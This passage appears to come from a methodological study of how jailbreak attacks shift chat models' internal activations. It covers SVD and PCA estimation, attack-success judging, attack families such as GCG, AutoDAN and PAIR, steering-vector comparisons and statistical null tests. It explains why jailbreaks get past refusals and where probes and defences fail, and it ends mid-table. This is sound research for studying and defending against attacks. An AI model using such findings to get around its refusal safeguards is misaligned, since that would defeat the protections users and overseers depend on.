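If non-answers produce activations similar to those of refusals, the second term vanishes and the contrast only shrinks. But an attack full of odd characters may confuse the model and shift its activations a long way. If e = 0.3 and g − f is three times as long as s − f, the non-answers contribute 0.9 times the length of s − f and the real successes contribute 0.7 times, so the direction would reflect confusion more than compliance.

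A better judge checks whether the reply fulfils the attacker's original harmful request. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines success this way. Its judge does not receive the attacked prompt, because the attack may have changed the wording of the request beyond recognition.

Kirch and colleagues compared two widely used judges and found a correlation of 0.82 between the success rates the judges assigned to different datasets and models. This is reassuring about the rates, but the shift matrix depends on individual labels, and two judges can agree on a rate while disagreeing about which replies succeeded. An analyst should therefore read a sample of the supposed successes from every family.

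Chance also affects the labels. A chat model usually samples its replies at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. The model's activations at the last prompt token are the same each time, so the same shift can end up in either group. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled ten replies to each of 10,329 attacked prompts and scored each reply from 0 to 1. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and use the highest score to measure its success.

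For building the matrix, the average score seems better than the highest score. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten replies, so using the highest score would count many weak attacks as successes. An analyst can keep prompts with high averages as successes and those with averages near zero as failures, and leave out the rest.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a similar filter to find directions for traits such as altruism. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100, and the study kept only pairs in which the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one scored less than 50. This removes pairs with a response on the wrong side of 50, but a pair scoring 50 and 49 would still qualify. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores would give a cleaner contrast but leave fewer pairs.

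### Near-duplicates and dominant families

Many attacks are variations on a few templates. Xu and colleagues rate 12 of the 34 attacks in their survey as low in diversity, meaning that each produces fewer than ten variants of a prompt for a single goal. Near-identical copies make a direction look more stable than it is. Suppose 200 rows come from 20 templates, with ten near-identical copies of each. Averaging the rows shrinks the random variation between templates by a factor of about √20, or 4.5, rather than the √200, or 14, expected from 200 independent rows.

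The split-half cosine, which compares the directions from two random halves of the data, does not reveal whether the direction depends on the particular templates used. Most templates will have prompts in both halves, so the two directions will agree even if a new set of templates would have given a different direction. The analyst should remove near-duplicates, first by template and then by similarity of wording, and keep each template's remaining prompts in the same half.

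A large family can determine v1 even if it contains no copies. If 90 attacks from one family all shift the activations by one unit in the same direction, and ten from another family shift them by one unit in a perpendicular direction, v1 is exactly the first family's direction, with an energy share of 0.9. With ten attacks from each family, the energy share falls to 0.5 and v1 is no longer unique. The high share in the first case therefore came from sampling more attacks from one family.

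Taking equal numbers from every family prevents this but discards data. Weighting the rows has much the same effect and keeps the data. It also helps to compute v1 with one family left out, then check whether that family's successes move further along v1 than its failures do.

Kirch and colleagues tested their probes this way. On families seen in training, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. On a family left out of training, it was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, though the probes did better on a model without explicit safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features. The probes may instead have partly learned to recognise families with high success rates. The researchers report balancing successes and failures across each dataset, but this would prevent the problem only if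 the balance also held within each family.

### Small samples and contradictory findings

Researchers have disagreed about whether jailbreaks take effect in a network's early, middle or late layers, and whether the effect builds up gradually. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, ACL 2025) attributes the disagreement to small samples, typically of about 100 prompts. The study's dataset for one model, Vicuna-7B, has 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless, 8,556 plainly harmful, and 3,951 from seven jailbreak methods.

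The researchers repeated earlier analyses with more data and got different results. At the first layer, with 100 prompts of each type, most jailbreak activations lay among the harmless ones. With 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, half of the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful prompts. At layer 14, jailbreaks fell between the two groups with 60 prompts per type but on the harmful side with 500.

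This shows that the earlier plots were fragile, but sample size may not be the only reason. At the first layer, the comparison also changed the proportions of the groups. The researchers used PCA there, which fits its axes to the whole dataset, so making two groups much larger can change the plot even if the original sample was perfectly representative. At layer 14 they used t-SNE, which they say distorts the overall arrangement of points. Drawing many samples of 100 and measuring how much v1 varies between them would isolate the effect of sample size.

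A large total can also hide an uneven mixture. The table lists the seven families and, for six of them, the share of prompts that the undefended model refused in a later test reported by Gao and colleagues.

| Jailbreak family | Prompts | Refused without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 1,872 | 82% |
| AutoDAN | 520 | 2.5% |
| COLD-Suffix | 436 | 60% |
| ArtPrompt | 361 | Not reported |
| GCG-Individual | 340 | 5% |
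| GCG-Universal | 312 | 87.5% |
| PAIR | 110 | 28% |

AdvPrompter supplies 47% of the jailbreak prompts, 17 times as many as PAIR. Multiplying the refusal rates by the sample counts gives whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that the refusal test used these same prompts. If it did, the model refused about 59% of the prompts from these six families. Most of the attacks may therefore have failed, although the study describes them as successful. The study judged responses using a list of refusal phrases, which could have missed further failures.

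Gao and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts occupy a bounded region of the activation space and that jailbreaks work by moving them outside it, most strongly in the early and middle layers. They also pushed harmful prompts in random directions and found that the model refused less often the farther they pushed. If leaving the region in any direction is enough, successful jailbreaks need not share a direction.

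They used this idea to build a defence that pulls extreme activation values back towards the average. In their larger test, it raised the refusal rate from 28% to 92% for PAIR, but only from 2.5% to 21% for AutoDAN. The region may therefore describe some attack families better than others.

### Which token to read

A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn. Analysts can read the activations at the last token of the request or at the last token of the template. The activations at either position can depend on the whole request, but the two positions can give different directions.

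*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared the two positions on three chat models. It examined harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, because these cases separate harmfulness from refusal. The activations mostly resembled those of other requests with the same harmfulness at the last request token, and those of requests that had received the same response at the last template token. Removing the closing tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 7B, so these tokens apparently contribute to the refusal.

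The last template token is therefore probably the better choice for studying why a model complies. It is also the same token in the original and attacked prompts. If an attack appends a string of characters, the last request token changes, and part of the shift measured there reflects that change. Ball and colleagues used the last token of the instruction, so their vectors may partly reflect the network's representation of how harmful the request is.

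Averaging over all the prompt's tokens reduces the dependence on any one of them but dilutes signals that appear in only a few. In a 500-token template, a 20-token request would make up 4% of the average. Max pooling instead takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the options for detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics and max pooling for the other two. A drawback of max pooling for attacks is that a longer prompt gives each coordinate more chances to reach a high value.

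Some studies average over the model's response instead. *Persona Matters* (2026) does this to find directions for personality traits, whereas *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the last prompt token because it captures the model's state before it generates anything. The last prompt token suits attacks better because activations from later in the response reflect the answer or refusal the model has already written, so v1 may describe the consequences of the attack. The judge's labels are also based on that text, so v1 could easily match them.

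An analyst can test the choice of token position by recomputing v1 with harmless requests inside the same attack templates. If the same direction appears, v1 at that position probably reflects the template.

### Which layer to read

Middle layers are a common default. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through each model, citing earlier work in which middle layers were the most effective for changing behaviour. A fixed rule stops the analyst from searching for the layer that gives the best-looking results, but it can miss the layer where a direction forms.

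*Steering at the Source* (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for personality traits throughout two models and compared them across layers by cosine similarity. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, changed sharply at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and then stayed stable. An analyst can make the same comparison for attacks by computing v1 at every layer. If v1 is still changing direction near the chosen layer, a result from that layer alone may not hold a few layers later.

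Choosing the layer where attacks and harmless prompts separate best has limited value. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, probes on the first, middle and last layers all scored at least 94% on familiar data, but only 23% to 46% on harmful prompts from another dataset. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a separate classifier at each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, but explicitly declined to treat good separation as evidence that a layer causes the jailbreak.

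The choice of layer can also depend on the question. Angell and colleagues wanted to predict whether a jailbreak for one model would work on another, and chose a point 80% of the way through each network because it predicted this best. Anyone who selects a layer by its results this way needs to run the final test only on attacks set aside beforehand, since the best of 32 layers will usually look good by chance on the data used to select it.

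## Centring, scaling and sign: what the top singular vector computes

Raw SVD, centred PCA and a plain average can return three different vectors from the same shift matrix, sometimes at right angles to one another, and software doesn't always make clear which it computes. Much of the difference comes from how each method treats the mean shift, which is the average of the rows.

### The mean and the spread

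Project every row of D onto a unit vector v. The projections are n ordinary numbers, and for any set of numbers the average square equals the squared average plus the variance. If m is the mean shift, then

average of (dᵢ·v)² = (m·v)² + variance of the projections on v

Since this holds for every v, it also holds as an equation between matrices:

DᵀD/n = mmᵀ + C

The left side is the uncentred second moment. C is the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction, and mmᵀ is the outer product of the mean shift with itself, which contributes (m·v)² along v. Raw SVD finds the direction v that maximises the sum of the two contributions. Centred PCA first subtracts m from every row, which removes mmᵀ and leaves only C. Difference-in-means ignores C and returns m.

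If the variance is the same in all directions, v1 lies along the mean shift. Otherwise v1 depends on the squared length of the mean shift, ‖m‖², the variance a along the mean shift, and the largest variance b in any direction. When the mean shift lies along an eigenvector of C, v1 lies along the mean shift if ‖m‖² + a is greater than b, and along the direction of largest variance if it is smaller.

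v1 generally depends on both the mean shift m and the variance. For example, if all the variance lies along one line at 45° to m and equals ‖m‖², the two terms have equal weight and v1 lies halfway between the two directions, 22.5° from each.

A short argument limits how far v1 can stray. Let q be the squared cosine between v1 and the mean shift. Along v1 the average squared projection is at most ‖m‖²q + b, and along the mean shift it is exactly ‖m‖² + a. Because v1 maximises this quantity, the first cannot be smaller than the second, so

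q ≥ 1 − (b − a)/‖m‖²

If the mean shift has length 10, a = 5 and b = 20, then q is at least 0.85 and the cosine is at least 0.92. An analyst can compute the length, a and b from the matrix to see whether the choice between v1 and the mean matters.

The energy share doesn't show whether v1 matches the direction of the mean shift. Suppose the shifts have a mean of length 1 and a variance of 0.01 in each of 1,000 directions. Given enough examples, v1 is exactly the direction of the mean, yet its energy share is only 1.01/11, or about 9%.

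### Centring can delete the shared shift

For example, four attacks might shift the activations by (3, 2, 0), (3, −2, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). Every attack moves them three units along the first coordinate, and each also moves them along one other coordinate. The squared entries sum to 46, and the first coordinate contributes 36 of that. Raw SVD therefore returns (1, 0, 0), the direction of the mean shift, as the top singular vector, with 78% of the energy.

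Centred PCA subtracts (3, 0, 0) from each row and leaves (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Its first component is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the shared shift and accounts for 80% of the variance. The centred and uncentred percentages have different denominators. The centred direction holds 8 of the 10 units of energy that remain after centring, but only 17% of the original energy.

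A fault reported in repeng, a software library, is a more extreme case. The library computes steering vectors, which users add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *representation engineering*, the library's author, vgel, describes the method as taking the difference between the hidden states of positive and negative examples and running single-component PCA on the differences. *Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, points out that this fails when the positive prompt is the same in every pair and only the negative prompts vary.

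If p is the activation vector for the fixed positive prompt and nᵢ is the one for the i-th negative prompt, each row is p − nᵢ, and the mean row is p minus the average of the nᵢ. Subtracting this mean from each row cancels p and leaves only the variation among the negatives. The first component is therefore the first component of the negatives alone and doesn't depend on the positive prompt.

The measurements in bamdad's post agree with this. Ignoring sign, the cosine between the library's vector and the negatives' first component was 1.000 at every layer. The vector's split-half cosine was about 0.1–0.4, against about 0.98 for difference-in-means. These stability figures depend on bamdad's measurements, but the cancellation follows from the algebra alone. The instability was a lucky warning, because if the negatives had varied mainly along one line, the vector would have been stable and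 still unrelated to the concept.

The report covers only the fixed-positive case, not repeng's usual pairs, in which both prompts vary. Centring removes the mean difference from those pairs too, but the first component can still be right. If the shifts share a direction and differ in strength, such as (2, 0) and (4, 0), subtracting the mean leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the first component still lies along the shared direction. That may be why such code can seem to work for a long time. According to the change log on Safety CLI's *Repeng* page, version 0.3.1 added an alternative called "pca_center", described as more accurate, but kept the old method as the default.

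The second fault bamdad found is that repeng gave a different vector on each run for the same input. At the widths typical of language models, the library's PCA routine switches to a randomised approximation of the SVD, and repeng did not fix the random seed. The difference was too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to 0.52–0.90. Fixing the seed would make the result repeatable without making it accurate, so the exact solver, which bamdad recommends, is the better remedy. A shift matrix with a few hundred rows is small enough for it.

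### When to centre, and how to undo it

Some analysts centre the differences because the mean contains only an effect they want to remove. Contrast-consistent search, a method for testing whether a model represents statements as true, writes each text twice, once with a positive label and once with a negative one. Every difference between the two versions includes the change of label, whichever label is correct. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that the method removes this shared effect by normalising the two groups separately. Which label is correct varies from text to text, so that information remains. PCA on the remaining differences worked almost as well as the full method.

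An analyst could try the same with a mixture of successful and failed attacks that share a template. Centring would remove the template, but the largest remaining variation may not be between successes and failures. In the previous section's invented example of two requests, centred PCA on all four shifts returns the third coordinate, the interaction between template and request, with 80% of the variance, while the compliance coordinate accounts for the other 20%.

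Many PCA routines centre the data automatically. An analyst who wants raw SVD can include every shift twice, once with each sign, so that the mean is exactly zero and centring changes nothing. The duplication leaves the directions of the SVD unchanged because a row and its negative have the same squared projections. Subtracting the midpoint of each pair of activations from both members has the same effect, since it produces half the shift and its negative.

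Flipping the sign of each row at random brings the mean of the rows close to zero. The expected squared length of that mean is 1/n of the average squared row length, so with 500 rows centring removes about 0.2% of the total squared length. "PCA of differences" can therefore refer to different computations in two papers, depending on whether the differences all ran from negative to positive or had random signs.

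### Shifts that point both ways

Now suppose half the shifts are (1, 4) and half are (1, −4). Every attack moves the activations one unit along the first coordinate, perhaps towards compliance. Half the attacks also move them four units up the second coordinate and half move them four units down, perhaps because half make the request more formal and half make it less formal.

The average squared projection is 1 along the first coordinate and 16 along the second, so v1 is (0, 1), with 16/17 or 94% of the energy. The mean shift is (1, 0). Centred PCA gives the same direction as v1 here because the spread outweighs the mean. It would be accurate to report that one direction explains 94% of the movement, but the attacks have no shared movement along that direction.

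The mean and v1 differ because they solve different problems. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), Im and Li prove that the mean of the differences is the fixed vector that leaves the smallest average squared error. The proof takes one line, since for any fixed vector u

average of ‖dᵢ − u‖² = ‖m − u‖² + total variance

and the right side is smallest when u = m. SVD instead lets every example have its own multiple of the vector, including a negative one. With this freedom, v1 leaves an average squared error of only 1 in the example. As a single push for all the examples it is useless. A push of length t along v1 leaves an error of 17 + t², which is worse than the 17 that comes from not pushing at all. A push along the mean leaves 16.

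An analyst building one fixed correction for a defence therefore needs the mean, while one looking for a line along which attacks move a network, in either direction, needs v1. Im and Li's result also concerns distance in activation space, and a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour.

### Choosing a sign

The sign of v1 is arbitrary, so analysts usually flip v1 if its dot product with the mean shift is negative, which is equivalent to EasySteer's rule. Positive projections then correspond to the direction in which the attacks push on average.

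In the example of opposite pushes, the dot product is exactly zero, and with real data it would be a small number whose sign is an accident of sampling. It helps to report how much the sign means:

r = |m·v1| / √(σ1²/n)

The ratio r is the size of the average projection divided by the root-mean-square projection. It runs from 0, when the pushes cancel, to 1, when every example moves equally far in the same direction. Its square is the fraction of v1's energy that comes from the mean. In the four-row example r is 1, and in the example with opposite pushes it is 0. The share of examples with a positive projection is also useful, because a few very long shifts can raise r on their own.

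If r is small, an analyst should describe v1 as an axis and not claim that attacks push the network in a particular direction along it. Splitting the data by attack family may restore a clear sign within each family. Anyone using v1 to change behaviour should test both signs, as with SVD-Universal. Two runs that found the same axis can produce versions of v1 with a cosine of −1, so comparisons should use the cosine's absolute value. Averaging vectors from different layers before aligning their signs can cancel them out.

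A sign rule also cannot detect a subtraction done in the wrong order, because flipping the sign of every row flips the mean too. Errors of this kind reach working software. The notes to *cvector*, a change to the tool that computes control vectors in llama.cpp, include fixing an inverted vector, removing an earlier "inverted pca hotfix" and adding a method based on the mean.

### One long row

Squaring gives long shifts a lot of influence. Suppose nine attacks have the shift (1, 0) and a tenth has (0, 10). The nine contribute 9 to the sum of squares and the tenth contributes 100, so the tenth alone sets v1 to (0, 1), with 92% of the energy. It also moves the mean shift to (0.9, 1), turning it more than halfway towards the tenth attack's direction, but the mean still has a component along the direction of the other nine.

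Dividing each row by its length, as SVD-Universal does, turns the tenth row into (0, 1). The sums of squares are now 9 and 1, and v1 is (1, 0) with an energy share of 0.9. But this scaling also gives tiny shifts as much weight as large ones. If an attack barely moved the activations, the direction of its shift may be mostly noise, so an analyst might prefer to drop that attack before scaling.

The average of the unit-length rows is another option, and Nguyen and Leng give a statistical argument for it. They treat the unit shifts as independent draws from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere. Its density is proportional to exp(κμ·x), where μ is the mean direction and κ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. The log-likelihood of n shifts is then κμ·(x₁ + … + xₙ) plus terms that do not involve μ, so it is largest when μ points along the sum, which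 has the same direction as the average.

Under this distribution, a shift that points directly away from μ is the least likely. Replacing μ·x with its square gives the Watson distribution, in which x and −x are equally likely. For positive κ, the log-likelihood then increases with the sum of squared projections onto μ, so the best estimate of μ is the top singular vector of the unit-length rows. Choosing between averaging and SVD therefore means assuming either that the attacks cluster around a direction or that they cluster along an axis.

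The geometric median resists outliers even better. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the rows, without squaring the distances, and software finds it by repeatedly averaging the rows with less weight on the distant ones. If nine of ten rows are at (1, 0), the geometric median is exactly (1, 0), however long the tenth row is. It isn't always unique. If half the rows are (1, 4) and half are (1, −4), every point on the line segment between them has the same total distance. PCA also has robust forms. Lengerich (2019) ran PCA on differences between samples instead of on the samples themselves, and included a variant designed to withstand noisy samples.

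The table gives the unit direction that each estimator returns for the three small matrices.

| Estimator | Four rows with a shared shift | Opposite pushes | One long row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.74) |
| Mean of unit shifts | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.11) |
| Geometric median | (1, 0, 0) | Not unique | (1, 0) |
| Raw SVD | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| SVD of unit shifts | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
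| Centred PCA | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.10, −1.00) |
| PCA with both signs of each row | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Scaling individual coordinates is a separate decision, and SVD is sensitive to it. Dividing the second coordinate by 8 turns the opposite pushes into (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Now v1 is (1, 0), with 80% of the energy, although only the units have changed. The mean shift is (1, 0) both before and after scaling. When a few coordinates of a network's activations take much larger values than the rest, they can dominate v1 simply because of their size.

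Nguyen and Leng also try a gentler rescaling. Before summing the shifts, they divide each one by its length, measured using the covariance of the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent the entries in its vocabulary). This changes each shift's weight in the sum but not its direction.

### Comparisons on language models

Im and Li also compared four kinds of steering vector in practice. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and seven behaviours, among them refusal, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and wealth seeking. Their training pairs repeated a two-option question with a different answer letter at the end, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They added each vector at layer 13, chose its multiplier on a validation set and tested it on held-out questions. A good vector raises the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour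 when added and lowers it when subtracted. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the probabilities were:

| Steering vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of differences | 71% | 23% |
| PCA of differences | 53% | 42% |
| PCA of all activations | 53% | 45% |
| Weights of a trained classifier | 56% | 33% |

The mean had the best probability for every behaviour in both tests. When the model wrote free answers and GPT-4 graded them, the mean produced the largest change for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three, so PCA of differences did not come first for any behaviour.

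Two flaws in the comparison weaken the case against PCA. Im and Li normalised the PCA vectors to length one and left the mean at its natural length, but chose the multipliers for both from the same six values, 0.5 to 3. If the mean was much longer than one unit, the PCA vectors were applied at a much smaller size. On refusal, PCA of differences moved the probability only from 63% when subtracted to 64% when added, while the mean moved it from 23% to 88%. Either a vector that is too short or one that points in the wrong direction would have such a small effect. The test of added vectors also allowed only positive multipliers, so any PCA vector that came out reversed could only make the results worse.

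Direction seems to be part of the explanation. Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility, and the positive and negative examples differed along a line almost perpendicular to the PCA vector, as the identity predicts for centred PCA. They describe the method as finding the direction of greatest variance, which implies that they centred the data, so their result is little evidence about raw SVD.

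They also found that adding the mean lowered the target answer's probability on questions where the model already favoured that answer. This happened for all seven behaviours, with drops of 53 percentage points for survival instinct and 44 for corrigibility. The classifier's vector raised the probability slightly in every case. The mean is the best fixed step from negative to positive examples, but adding it to an example that is already positive may overshoot. An analyst who subtracts an average attack shift as a defence should therefore check how this affects ordinary prompts.

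*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, avoids the problem of length. It scaled the vectors for difference-in-means and both PCA methods to length one, then tried 14 strengths for each concept and picked the one that worked best on separate instructions. It tested 500 concepts on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model graded the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2 each, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades.

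| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Centred PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Difference-in-means beat both PCA methods at detecting concepts and at steering the model, but it steered far less well than prompting. The linear probe matched difference-in-means at detection but steered less than half as well, so here too, accurate prediction did not guarantee a strong causal effect. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot.

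Neither PCA method in the benchmark uses matched shifts. The first centres the positive examples on their own average, which removes the gap between the groups, so it can find the concept only if the concept's strength varies among the positive examples. The second, which Wu and colleagues call linear artificial tomography, divides activations into random pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales each difference to length one and applies PCA.

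Random pairing weakens the concept's signal. Suppose the two groups are equally large, with a gap g between their averages and the same covariance W within each. Before scaling to unit length, the second moment of the differences is 2W + ½ggᵀ, because about half the pairs contain two examples from the same group. Pairing every positive example with a random negative one would give 2W + ggᵀ, doubling the signal for the same noise, and well-matched pairs would also cancel some of the noise. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between using all the examples and using only the positive ones for either PCA method, probably because the ordinary variation in the text was so large that the gap hardly affected the first component.

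Im and Li attribute their PCA of differences to the same 2023 work on representation engineering as Wu and colleagues do, but Im and Li always subtract the negative member of a matched pair, while Wu and colleagues subtract at random. Neither team ran an uncentred SVD on matched shifts, the method that most closely corresponds to v1. The two studies give good reason to distrust centred PCA and to compute difference-in-means as a baseline, but they don't show how often v1 would do worse than that baseline.

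On some data, the estimators give nearly the same direction. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* compared directions from several methods at layer 15 of a language model and found high cosines between all of them except the one from logistic regression. The bound on q implies that v1 and the mean will agree when the mean shift is large compared with the spread. Computing both takes seconds, and if their cosine is low, the analyst should check the individual projections to see whether the attacks push in both directions or a few long rows dominate.

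## Telling a shared direction from chance

SVD returns a v1 even for random numbers. To tell whether v1 reflects something the attacks share, an analyst needs to compare the observed singular values with a null spectrum, the singular values expected when the examples share no direction. The null spectrum depends on the number of examples, the number of coordinates and how unevenly the activations vary.

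### What unrelated shifts produce

The simplest null is a matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and equal variance τ². For a large matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues of DᵀD/n, which are the squared singular values divided by n, fill a continuous band that statisticians call the bulk. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a noise reference for activations, puts the upper edge of the bulk at

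τ²(1 + √(d/n))²

If every shift has length one, τ² is 1/d and the total energy is n, so the edge corresponds to

top energy share ≈ (1/√n + 1/√d)²

For 64 random unit shifts in 4,096 dimensions, this share is (1/8 + 1/64)², or about 2%. If the shifts are spread evenly over only 20 dimensions, it rises to (1/8 + 1/√20)², or about 12%, even though they still have no preferred direction.

The 2% figure is usually the wrong comparison because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose one direction holds 10% of a network's ordinary variation and the rest spreads evenly over the other 4,095. Then 64 unrelated shifts would give an energy share of about 11%, and v1 would mostly follow that direction even without any attacks. An analyst who compared the 11% with 2% would wrongly attribute the higher share to the attacks.

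The null therefore has to match the covariance of the activations. *A new approach for estimating the number of spikes* (2026) estimates mathematically where the bulk of the eigenvalues ends for Gaussian noise with a general covariance, then counts the eigenvalues beyond that edge. Building a null from data is simpler when the network is accessible.

### Building a null from the data

The procedures below share the same outline:

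1. Compute a statistic on the shift matrix, such as the energy share of v1.
2. Build a null matrix with the same number of rows.
3. Compute the same statistic on the null matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the null values that are at least as large as the observed one, add 1, and divide by 1,000.

The result is a p-value. The procedures differ in how they build the null matrix, and hence in what a small p-value means.

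Parallel analysis, which dates from 1965, usually shuffles the entries of each column independently. Each coordinate keeps its values, but the entries in a row no longer come from the same example, so correlations between coordinates disappear.

Shuffling the values within each column keeps the column's mean, so with raw SVD the test can miss a shift that all the attacks share. If every attack produced exactly the same shift, shuffling would leave the matrix unchanged and the p-value would be 1. Column shuffling therefore suits a centred matrix, where it tests for shared variation around the mean.

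Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) show in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* that shuffling also fails when some examples are noisier than others. They simulated a matrix of pure noise with 500 rows, half with a variance of 0.1 and half with 0.9. Shuffling mixed the noisier rows with the less noisy ones, which lowered the largest singular values, so the original noise would have appeared to contain many real components. In another simulation, which had one real component, the method selected eleven.

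Their alternative flips the sign of each entry with probability one half. Every entry keeps its size, so noisy rows stay noisy, but the column averages shrink towards zero, which makes a push that is constant across rows detectable. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, an analyst who makes T flipped matrices and requires the original matrix to score higher than all of them has a false alarm rate of at most 1/(T + 1).

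In simulations of pure noise with 60 rows and 5,000 columns, roughly the shape of a small shift matrix, entry flipping and column shuffling each falsely detected a component in 1% of runs. Three other published methods did so in every run.

The coordinates of activations are not independent. If the 20 dimensions that the 64 shifts occupy do not line up with individual neurons, each shift has small entries in all 4,096 coordinates. Shuffling or flipping the entries separately scatters the shifts over the whole space, so the null share is about 2%. The observed share is 12%, so the test gives a highly significant result even though the shifts have no shared direction.

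Hong and colleagues handle correlated entries by flipping their signs together in blocks. In their simulation, only the block version found the right number of components at every level of correlation they tried. But the blocks must be known and independent of one another, and for activations the only safe block is usually the whole row.

Flipping whole rows cannot test the energy share, because it leaves DᵀD unchanged. It can test the mean shift:

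1. Compute the length of the mean shift.
2. Multiply each row by +1 or −1 at random and recompute the length.
3. Repeat and rank the observed length among the flipped ones.

Randomly flipping the rows' signs preserves the length of every row and all the correlations between coordinates, and destroys only the rows' tendency to point the same way. The test is valid if, under the null, the rows are independent and a shift is as likely as its opposite. Near-copies of a template aren't independent, so they should be flipped together. The same flips show how large the ratio r from the previous section would be by chance. Under random signs, r² averages exactly 1/n, so with 64 examples an r of about 0.13 is no more than chance would produce.

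To test the energy share against the network's own covariance, the analyst can use shifts between random pairs of unattacked prompts:

1. Draw 2n unattacked prompts from a large pool and pair them at random.
2. Subtract one member of each pair from the other, at the layer and token position used for the attacks.
3. Scale the differences so that their lengths match those of the attack shifts.
4. Compute the energy share, and repeat with new pairs.

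The null rows vary most along the directions where the network's activations ordinarily vary most, but they contain no effect of an attack. However, two unrelated prompts also differ in topic, while an attack shift compares matched prompts, so topic largely cancels out. If topics vary mainly along a few directions, the null share will be high and the test may miss a real attack direction. If topics vary along many directions but almost any edit to a prompt moves the activations along the same few, the null share will be too low.

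A useful second comparison is with shifts from harmless edits of similar length, such as adding a neutral paragraph to each request. These shifts may also share a direction, so a small p-value against them would show that the attacks line up more closely than edits in general. The cosine between v1 and the top direction of each null is also useful, since a high value would mean that v1 is one of the network's usual directions of variation.

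| Null | Preserves | Destroys | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column | Each coordinate's average and variance | Correlations between coordinates, differences in noise between examples | Shared variation around the mean |
| Flip each entry | The size of every entry | Correlations between coordinates, the mean shift | Any shared direction, if coordinates are independent |
| Flip whole rows | Row lengths, correlations, v1 | Agreement on which way to point | The mean shift |
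| Random pairs of unattacked prompts | The network's ordinary covariance | The attack's effect, the matching of requests | Whether attacks line up more than ordinary differences do |

### The weakest direction that SVD can find

SVD can fail to find a shared direction that exists. The standard model of this is the spiked model, in which the data have equal noise in every direction plus extra movement along one direction, w. Let s be the average squared extra movement along w, divided by the noise variance in a single direction, and let g = d/n.

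SVD can detect w only if s is larger than √g. Above this threshold, the squared cosine between v1 and w approaches a limit for large matrices, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives in an equivalent form:

cos² = (1 − g/s²)/(1 + g/s)

*Sparse PCA* (2024) explains that below the threshold, the largest singular value is at the edge of the bulk and v1 is nearly perpendicular to w. Statisticians call the change at the threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it with 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions, where the threshold is √0.5, or about 0.71. It plots the eigenvalues for s = 1.5, above the threshold, where the formula gives a cosine of 0.76, and for s = 0.5, below it, where the limit of the cosine is zero.

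*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that in real samples, where n and d are fixed, the probability that v1 loses its relation to the true direction grows as the noise increases, without a sharp threshold.

Papers also measure s in different ways. The threshold is √g noise units for the extra variance along w, and 1 + √g for the total variance, which includes the noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* gives 1 + √g as the threshold for the extra variance. This makes little difference at g = 64, where it raises the threshold from 8 to 9, but at g = 1 it doubles the threshold from 1 to 2.

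The mean shift has no such threshold. If every example moves equally far along w in the same direction, the noise in the mean has variance 1/n per coordinate, and the squared cosine between the mean and w is about 1/(1 + g/s). This is the SVD formula without the factor that produces the threshold. The table compares the two for d = 4,096.

| Examples | SVD, s = 4 | Mean, s = 4 | SVD, s = 32 | Mean, s = 32 |
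|---|---|---|---|---|
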